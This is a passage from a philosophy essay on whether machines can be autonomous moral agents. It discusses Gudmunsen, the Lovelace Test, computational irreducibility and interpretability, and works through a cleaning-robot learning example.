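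The causal source is harder to identify when a machine learns. The vacuum cleaner waited by the back door at four o'clock because the children came home then, and it would have waited there at five if they had come at five. Although its designer best explains why it cleans at all, the children best explain when it waits by the door. By Gudmunsen's test, the robot seems to owe its lack of autonomy partly to the children, which can't be what he has in mind. The source we identify depends on which feature of the robot's behaviour we choose to explain.

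Gudmunsen counts only other agents as threats to autonomy, so natural forces can't undermine it. This is meant to protect the autonomy of people, whose desires for things like salt and sugar come from evolution. He also accepts a strange consequence of this view. Mele imagines that Beth acquires Ann's values by passing through an electrical field, with nobody responsible. Mele thinks Beth has lost her autonomy here too, but Gudmunsen thinks she has kept it. Similarly, if a burst of radiation scrambled a sophisticated robot's objective, the robot could be autonomous in pursuing the new one, but not if an engineer had made the same change.

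He concludes that designed agents can be autonomous only if their designers aren't the causal source of most of what they do. One suggestion is to choose a robot's desires at random. Gudmunsen doubts this would work, because a designer who wrote the list of possible desires would still have too much influence, and a robot with completely random desires probably wouldn't act coherently at all. Bringsjord's argument about PERI suggests a further objection, that a random choice may remove the designer's influence without putting the robot in charge.

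Gudmunsen has more hope for robots that evolve. He thinks designers could set up an artificial world in which simple organisms reproduce and compete until some of them respond to moral reasons. Their desires would then come from evolution, as many of ours do. But Hew counts evolutionary computing among the technologies that fail his test.

Gudmunsen agrees that designers remain the causal source in most systems that engineers now call evolutionary, where a person still chooses which programs survive. His proposal requires a world in which nobody selects for a particular result. But somebody still has to write the laws of that world and decide what its organisms need to survive, and different laws would produce different organisms.

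Hakli and Mäkelä follow Mele in saying that a value can be compelled even if no agent was its source. Evolving a robot therefore wouldn't satisfy them, even if it removed the designer's influence. An evolved robot that couldn't help wanting to survive would have a compelled value, just like a robot whose engineer had programmed it to want this, or a human who can't help wanting food or company.

### Do parents program their children?

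If inherited desires can be compelled, perhaps the values we get from our parents can be too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that it depends on the kind of influence. In their view, upbringing and genes may determine a person's character without manipulating her, but in practice a robot can only get its character through a process that counts as manipulation.

This answer needs a way to distinguish engineers' influence on a robot from parents' influence on a child. Intending a result can't be enough to separate them, because parents do that too. A father may spend years trying to make his daughter honest, and we don't think she is less autonomous if he succeeds. It also can't be enough that engineers start before the robot can resist, since parents start before a child can judge what they teach her.

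Gudmunsen suggests that the extent of the influence matters. Ordinary parents are the source of some of their children's habits and tastes, but not of most of what the children later do. Friends, accidents, evolved desires and the children's own decisions matter more. Parents who indoctrinate a child from birth, for example in a cult, may have so much influence that the child isn't generally responsible as an adult.

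His view of the cult is plausible, but some people who grow up in cults later leave them. Suppose two sisters receive the same indoctrination, and at thirty both begin to doubt the leader. One reads his critics and leaves. The other can't act on her doubts because the cult has made her too frightened to take them seriously. Their parents influenced them equally, yet the first sister seems much more autonomous. Her autonomy seems to depend mostly on whether she can now examine what her parents gave her and reject it.

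History could still matter as evidence. If we know somebody brainwashed Beth, we have good reason to doubt that her approval of her new life shows much, since the brainwashers arranged it. We should be equally suspicious of a robot that praises the goals its makers gave it. But we could test both over time by seeing whether they ever change their minds when given a good reason to.

The possibility of copying a robot makes it harder to argue that its history matters in itself, and not just as evidence of whether it is autonomous. Suppose a robot spends twenty years among people, questions the goals it began with and replaces most of them with its own. A factory then makes an exact copy, including its memories. The next morning, each robot finds a lost wallet and keeps it, after weighing the same reasons in the same way. On a strict historical account, the original may be to blame but the copy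 is not, because the copy got all its values from a factory a few hours earlier. Yet the copy is just as able as the original to reconsider those values and return the wallet.

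## Is a robot's independence a capacity or a gap in what observers know?

A robot and its exact copy are equally able to reconsider their values, however they got those values. But people who call machines independent often do so because the machines' makers can't predict or explain what the machines do, which isn't an ability the machines have. Arguments of this kind go back at least to Alan Turing's reply to Ada Lovelace.

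In 1843, Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Samuel's claim that a machine puts out only what people have put in is a later version of the same objection.

Turing (1950) answered Lovelace's objection by first agreeing with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her lack of evidence for machines that could originate anything didn't show such machines were impossible. To the complaint that a machine never does anything "really new", he replied by asking who can be certain that his own original work didn't grow from a seed his teachers planted. He thought a better variant of the objection was that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because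 he calculated in a hurry. For example, he might assume that the voltage was the same at two points in a circuit, forget the assumption, and be astonished by the result.

In this answer, Turing replaced origination, which is about where an output comes from, with surprise, which depends on what somebody expected. If he had checked the voltage, the same machine would have done the same thing without surprising him. He knew that critics would credit the surprise to his own mind, and he replied that it takes just as much of a "creative mental act" to find a man or a book surprising. This is true, but a loose roof tile can surprise us too, so surprise doesn't show that the machine originated anything.

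Turing made a better point about a fallacy he thought common among philosophers and mathematicians, the assumption that a mind that grasps a fact also grasps all its consequences at once. People who assume this see no merit in working the consequences out. Turing was right that this work is valuable, but a pocket calculator does it too, so doing it doesn't make a machine independent of anyone.

Elsewhere in the paper, Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to study its replies and predict its answer to a new number. He wanted to show that people can fail to find the laws that govern a system even when those laws exist. The program is also a good counterexample to the idea that surprise is a mark of agency. It only turned numbers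 into other numbers, yet outsiders would find its replies much harder to predict than most people's behavior.

### The Lovelace Test

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) tried to restore the idea of origination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, they called Turing's answer "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst. They argued that computers do things we don't intend because we aren't clever or careful enough or because the hardware occasionally fails, and that none of this means a computer has originated something.

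A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it produces an output through a process it can repeat, not a hardware fluke, and if neither its designer nor anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how it did so. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) gives a fuller version, in which the explanation must appeal to the machine's architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

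The test from Bringsjord and colleagues depends partly on what the designer knows. Its requirement of a repeatable process concerns the machine, but it also requires that the designer be unable to explain the output. Bringsjord and colleagues describe this as an "epistemic relation" between the system, its output and its architect. They criticized Turing's notion of surprise as superficial, but the inability to explain that they put in its place is also a lack of knowledge, though a more thorough one.

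A machine can gain or lose independence without changing if the test is whether its designer can explain its output. Suppose a program writes a melody in 2001 that its designer can't explain, and she switches the computer off and locks it in a cupboard. In 2011 she learns a better method of analysis and works out how the program wrote the melody. The program then no longer passes the test, even though it has been switched off for ten years.

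Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that no machine can pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build the machine could also explain its output, given enough time. This would apply even to a machine that learns, since the designer could work out what data it must have learned from. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) takes nearly the opposite view, that networks which generate text or pictures after unsupervised learning come closer to passing, because no expert is behind their output. The two papers disagree largely because they assume different amounts of effort by the person explaining the output, and a test of the machine itself shouldn't depend on that effort.

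Riedl's replacement test gives a machine the same score whether or not its designer can explain what it produced. A judge asks for a certain kind of work that meets specific requirements, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rules out requests that would be unrealistic for an average person, and the machine's score is the average number of challenges it meets.

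The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests an even simpler standard, by which people originate something almost every time they talk, because they produce new sentences that suit the circumstances. This seems a reasonable meaning of "originate", and whether a sentence suits the circumstances doesn't depend on whether anyone predicted it. But origination is then an ordinary language skill, so a machine could have it without being any kind of moral agent.

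### Three observers and one cleaning robot

Suppose a cleaning robot can reach the kitchen along the hall or through the dining room, where a pile of boxes blocks the far door. It keeps an estimate of each route's value, starting at 0. After a trip, it moves the estimate for that route halfway towards the reward, which is 1 if it got through and 0 if it had to turn back. Engineers would say that its learning rate is 0.5. Its first two trips go along the hall:

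- After the first trip, the estimate is 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5.
- After the second trip, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75.

On 90% of trips, the robot takes the route with the higher estimate. On the other 10%, it chooses between the two routes at random, so the chance that it takes the hall next time is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Turing recommended a random element in learning machines because random trials are often a good way to find behaviour that works. A formula generates the robot's random numbers from a stored number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence.

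Three people try to predict the third trip. The table shows their uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

| Observer | What the observer knows | Chance given to the hall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | There are two routes | 50% | 1 bit |
| Engineer | The rule and the first two trips | 95% | 0.29 bits |
| Engineer's colleague | The rule, the trips and the seed | 100% or 0%, whichever is right | 0 bits |

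If independence were the same as unpredictability, the robot would be highly independent, slightly independent and not independent at all on a single trip, depending on who was forecasting. We can't choose among these answers by asking whose forecast is right, because each is reasonable given what that person knows. If the engineer explains the rule to the visitor, the visitor's uncertainty falls by 0.71 bits without any change in the robot.

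Replacing the seeded formula with a device that detects radioactive decay would make the robot less predictable without giving it any more say over where it goes. On the standard understanding of quantum physics, nobody could then know the choice beforehand, and the 5% chance of the dining room would be a real feature of the robot. But Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, accept the common argument that a decision isn't free just because it is random. The same applies to the random factor in Bringsjord's robot PERI.

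Other facts about the robot don't depend on what an observer knows. If somebody moves the boxes into the hall, the robot's next trip that way fails and its estimate for the hall drops from 0.75 to 0.375. It still usually chooses the hall until a random choice takes it through the dining room, which raises its estimate for that route to 0.5. After that it usually chooses the dining room. The visitor, the engineer and her colleague would all get this result if they moved the boxes, even if only two of them could explain it.

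### Processes without a shortcut

The best defence of unpredictability assumes an observer who already knows everything about the machine. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find out what it will do without working through essentially every step. Krumm and Müller contrast this with astronomy, where we can use Kepler's laws to calculate a gas planet's orbit without tracking its molecules. We can also take a shortcut in predicting Russell and Norvig's simple vacuum cleaner. Once both squares are clean, it moves back and forth, so we can tell where it will be after a million steps from the fact that a million is even.

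Rule 110 seems to have no such shortcut. It is a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to a fixed rule. A cell becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. A single 1 in a row of zeros produces 11, then 111, then 1101, then 11111. The pattern soon becomes complicated, and the obvious way to find the thousandth row is to work out the 999 before it. Philosophers use the related term "weak emergence" for large-scale patterns that follow from small-scale rules but can be derived only by simulation.

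Wolfram suggested that irreducibility explains why people seem to have free will. Bringsjord replied that this was "epistemologically correct" but "metaphysically wrong", since a will that appears free may not be free. This is a good reply, but it is in some tension with his own Lovelace Test, which also treats a limit on someone's knowledge as evidence about a machine.

The computer scientist Seth Lloyd found a similar limit on prediction. He proved that any general method for predicting what a decision-maker will decide within a given time must sometimes take longer than that time. This may explain why people feel they don't know what they will decide until they decide. But the limit applies to any machine that computes a yes or a no, including one that checks whether numbers are prime.

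In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) goes much further and argues that unpredictability is part of what autonomy is. He defines a system as autonomous if its internal states don't depend only on its present inputs, it can act in ways that outside stimuli don't fully determine, and it can both sense and change its surroundings. He then argues that such a system could imitate a universal computer by using its surroundings as memory. Predicting whether it will ever reach a certain state would therefore require solving the halting problem, which asks whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can solve it.

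The proof has a gap. Azadi gives the agent the universal computer's rules during the argument, so he shows only that a system with his three features *could* be that powerful, not that every such system is. The automatic shop door seems to have all three features, yet its behaviour is easy to predict.

Many particular cases are also easy to predict without a general method. A laptop with enough memory can run any program, so nobody has a method for telling whether each of those programs will stop. We still know that pressing the A key in a word processor will type an "a".

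An unpredictable system might not be autonomous, even if every autonomous system is unpredictable. Azadi's example of an irreducible process is Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that has no goals and nothing to decide. He could fairly reply that the row lacks his other conditions for agency, but then those conditions are what distinguish an agent from a row of cells. He also denies that any artificial system, however complex, can have genuine agency. Since computers can run Rule 110, his verdict on machines must rest on something other than unpredictability. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) avoids this problem because it starts from a separate account of agency and does not infer agency from the difficulty of a computation.

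The weather is another awkward case, because we don't conclude that a storm is an agent even though forecasters simulate the atmosphere step by step and small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. Forecasts do run faster than the weather, because they leave out detail. A forecaster can say that it will rain in Leeds tomorrow without knowing where each drop will land. Whether a process has a shortcut therefore depends partly on what we want to know about it. Similarly, a robot's designer may have no quick way to work out its exact path through a crowded room, but can easily predict that it will sometimes bump into people.

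Krumm and Müller try to keep what is right in the idea while dropping its requirement about speed. They imagine a cook, John Smith, in a fully deterministic world. One evening, scientists scan him and his apartment, enter the data into a computer locked in a safe, and have the computer calculate what he will make for breakfast. The next morning, he thinks of his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The computer may finish before or after breakfast. Krumm and Müller argue that whether John chose freely must have the same answer in both cases, so the speed at which anyone could predict his choice can't matter.

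They think it matters whether every successful simulation must contain something that corresponds to John's thoughts about his wife. If so, we can say that those thoughts are the source of his choice and that the computer has only reproduced them. They call this property computational sourcehood and conjecture that most computations have it, though they haven't proved a precise version.

If most computations can be simulated only by reproducing their steps, that property is too common to pick out agents. Even a simulation of Rule 110 would have to reproduce its rows. John's case is convincing because the computer must reproduce a memory that gives him a reason to cook one thing instead of another, whereas a simulation of a dishwasher would reproduce a timer. This version of the argument relies on what goes on inside the agent rather than on what observers can predict, and that seems to make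 it stronger.

### What happens when researchers can read the network?

The developers of a neural network can inspect every number in it and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Under a criterion based on opacity, like the Lovelace Test, this counts in the network's favour. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do, had made such criteria harder to defend by 2025–26. Researchers look for patterns of activity in a language model that correspond to recognisable ideas, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the output changes as they expect. Their explanations are still far from complete.

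Suppose a care robot speaks more quietly at certain times, and nobody knows why. Researchers then find a pattern in its network that is active when a patient seems to be asleep. When they suppress the pattern, the robot speaks at its normal volume. If the robot's independence consisted in nobody being able to explain this habit, the discovery would have made the robot less independent without changing how it works, and the manufacturer could have preserved its independence by refusing to fund the research.

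If a robot's agency depends on observers being unable to explain its behavior, the robot would gradually lose that agency as explanations improved. Floridi warned that advances in neuroscience could remove human agency in the same way.

But the discovery might equally well support the view that the robot is an agent of some kind. It suggests that the robot speaks quietly because somebody is asleep, which is a good reason to do so. If the researchers had found that it responds only to the lights being off, and speaks quietly even in an empty dark room, we would have less reason to consider it an agent. An explanation of how the robot works can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for its agency, whereas on the opacity view any successful explanation weakens it.

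Explaining a machine is also different from predicting it. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often know little about its inner workings but still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Rule 110 is the opposite case, because anyone can learn the rule in a minute and still have no idea what the thousandth row will look like. A machine might therefore pass the Lovelace Test even if its designer can fully predict its behaviour.

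### Capacities that are the same for every observer

If independence is a capacity, it should show in how the machine would behave in different circumstances, as the cleaning robot's learning did when the boxes moved. The table lists three candidate capacities and a test for each.

| Capacity | Test | Results that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to reasons | Change one morally important fact and keep everything else the same. Then change only trivial details. | The important fact makes no difference, or the trivial details do. |
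| Revising goals | Present good evidence that a goal is harming people, and watch what the machine does in new situations. Then try a bad argument. | The goal never changes, or it changes whenever somebody objects. |
| Reliance on experience over later instruction | Give identical machines different experiences and the same orders. Then give them the same experiences and different orders. | Only the orders make a difference. |

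To test for the first capacity, researchers could give a care robot 100 pairs of cases that differ only in whether the patient has refused treatment. Suppose the robot acts differently in 92 of the pairs. This is evidence of the capacity only if the robot also ignores irrelevant differences. If it also acts differently in 90 of 100 pairs that differ only in the colour of the patient's pyjamas, it is erratic. The test can distinguish this robot from one that responds to refusals and ignores pyjama colour, whereas an observer who can't predict either robot would consider them equally independent.

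Gudmunsen thinks that artificial systems can in principle respond to moral reasons, but that many rely on moral deference, which means taking moral judgements from somebody else. Testers can adapt the test to detect deference. If the robot consults a record of what a panel of nurses approved, they could alter it so that the nurses seem to approve of ignoring a patient who can't breathe. A robot that only defers will then ignore the patient, while one that responds to the patient's condition should at least hesitate.

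Revising goals is much more demanding. The test resembles the one for the refund agent, but it includes a bad argument to rule out machines that give up their goals under any pressure, since those are just easy to manipulate. The cleaning robot fails completely, because it can learn that the hall is blocked, but nothing it encounters could lead it to revise the value of 1 placed on reaching the kitchen.

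The robot looks more independent when we consider how experience shapes its behavior. Suppose its twin works in a flat where the hall is blocked and the dining room is clear, and makes its first two trips through the dining room. The first robot now takes the hall 95% of the time and its twin only 5%, although they run the same program. If the owner can override both with a button, later instructions still take precedence over experience. But a robot that ignored the button wouldn't necessarily be more of a moral agent, since the button might just be broken. We admire a soldier who disobeys an order to shoot prisoners because she sees what is wrong with it, so resistance to instruction seems to matter morally only when the agent also responds to reasons.

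Repeated success is good evidence for all three capacities, even if the tester can't explain it. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) makes this point about creativity. We would call a black box creative if it kept producing masterpieces, because its consistency suggests that they come from an ability and not from luck. The ability consists in the box's internal organisation, and we don't need to know how that organisation arose. However, a machine could have a stored answer for every case in the test, so testers should use new cases and, where they can, look inside the machine.

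Floridi could object that testers also have to choose which features to record, so these capacities are relative to a level of abstraction too. Somebody who records only the robot's speed will indeed never notice that it responds to refusals, but that person has missed something. The visitor who gave the hall 50% hadn't missed anything about the robot's unpredictability, since for her it really was that unpredictable. We can be wrong about whether a machine has a capacity, which is a good sign that the capacity belongs to the machine.

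A capacity may be hard to detect and still belong to the machine. Gudmunsen discusses a similar point about consciousness. Some philosophers argue that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency, because people judge quite well who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. One reply is that a concept can have conditions that are hard or impossible to check. Whether or not consciousness is a condition of moral agency, this reply is sound in general, and it also applies to reasons and goals. If our tests can't tell whether a robot responds to reasons, we should say we don't know whether it does, not that it does for some observers.

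### What a designer's ignorance can show

Matthias used the unpredictability of learning machines to argue about their makers' responsibility. Particular people's knowledge matters for that purpose, because blame depends on what a person could have foreseen and so should vary from one observer to another.

Suppose the boxes are back in the dining room and the robot makes four trips a day. On one trip, it randomly picks the route through the dining room and trips an elderly guest. The engineer couldn't have said which trip would go that way, but she knew 5% would, or about one every five days. If she also knew people sit there, she could have foreseen this kind of accident. With the seed, she could have predicted the exact trip, but she didn't need it to fit a bumper or make the robot stop for people's feet. The visitor, who switched the robot on to be helpful and didn't know it chose routes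 at random, has a much better excuse.

None of this bears on whether the robot is an agent, because an outcome can be foreseeable or unforeseeable whether or not an agent causes it. A chemist may be unable to foresee a drug's rare side effect, and a firework manufacturer can foresee burns, but neither drugs nor fireworks are agents. A mother may have had no way of knowing that her adult son would commit fraud, yet he is responsible for it. If a man lends his car to a friend who has just announced that he will run somebody over, the man can foresee the killing, but the friend is still a moral agent and both are to blame.

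Even if the engineer has an excuse, the robot isn't automatically to blame, because it would have to meet the conditions of control and knowledge itself. The cleaning robot's only information about the dining room is the number 0, which records that the route didn't lead to the kitchen. It has no information about who might be sitting there.
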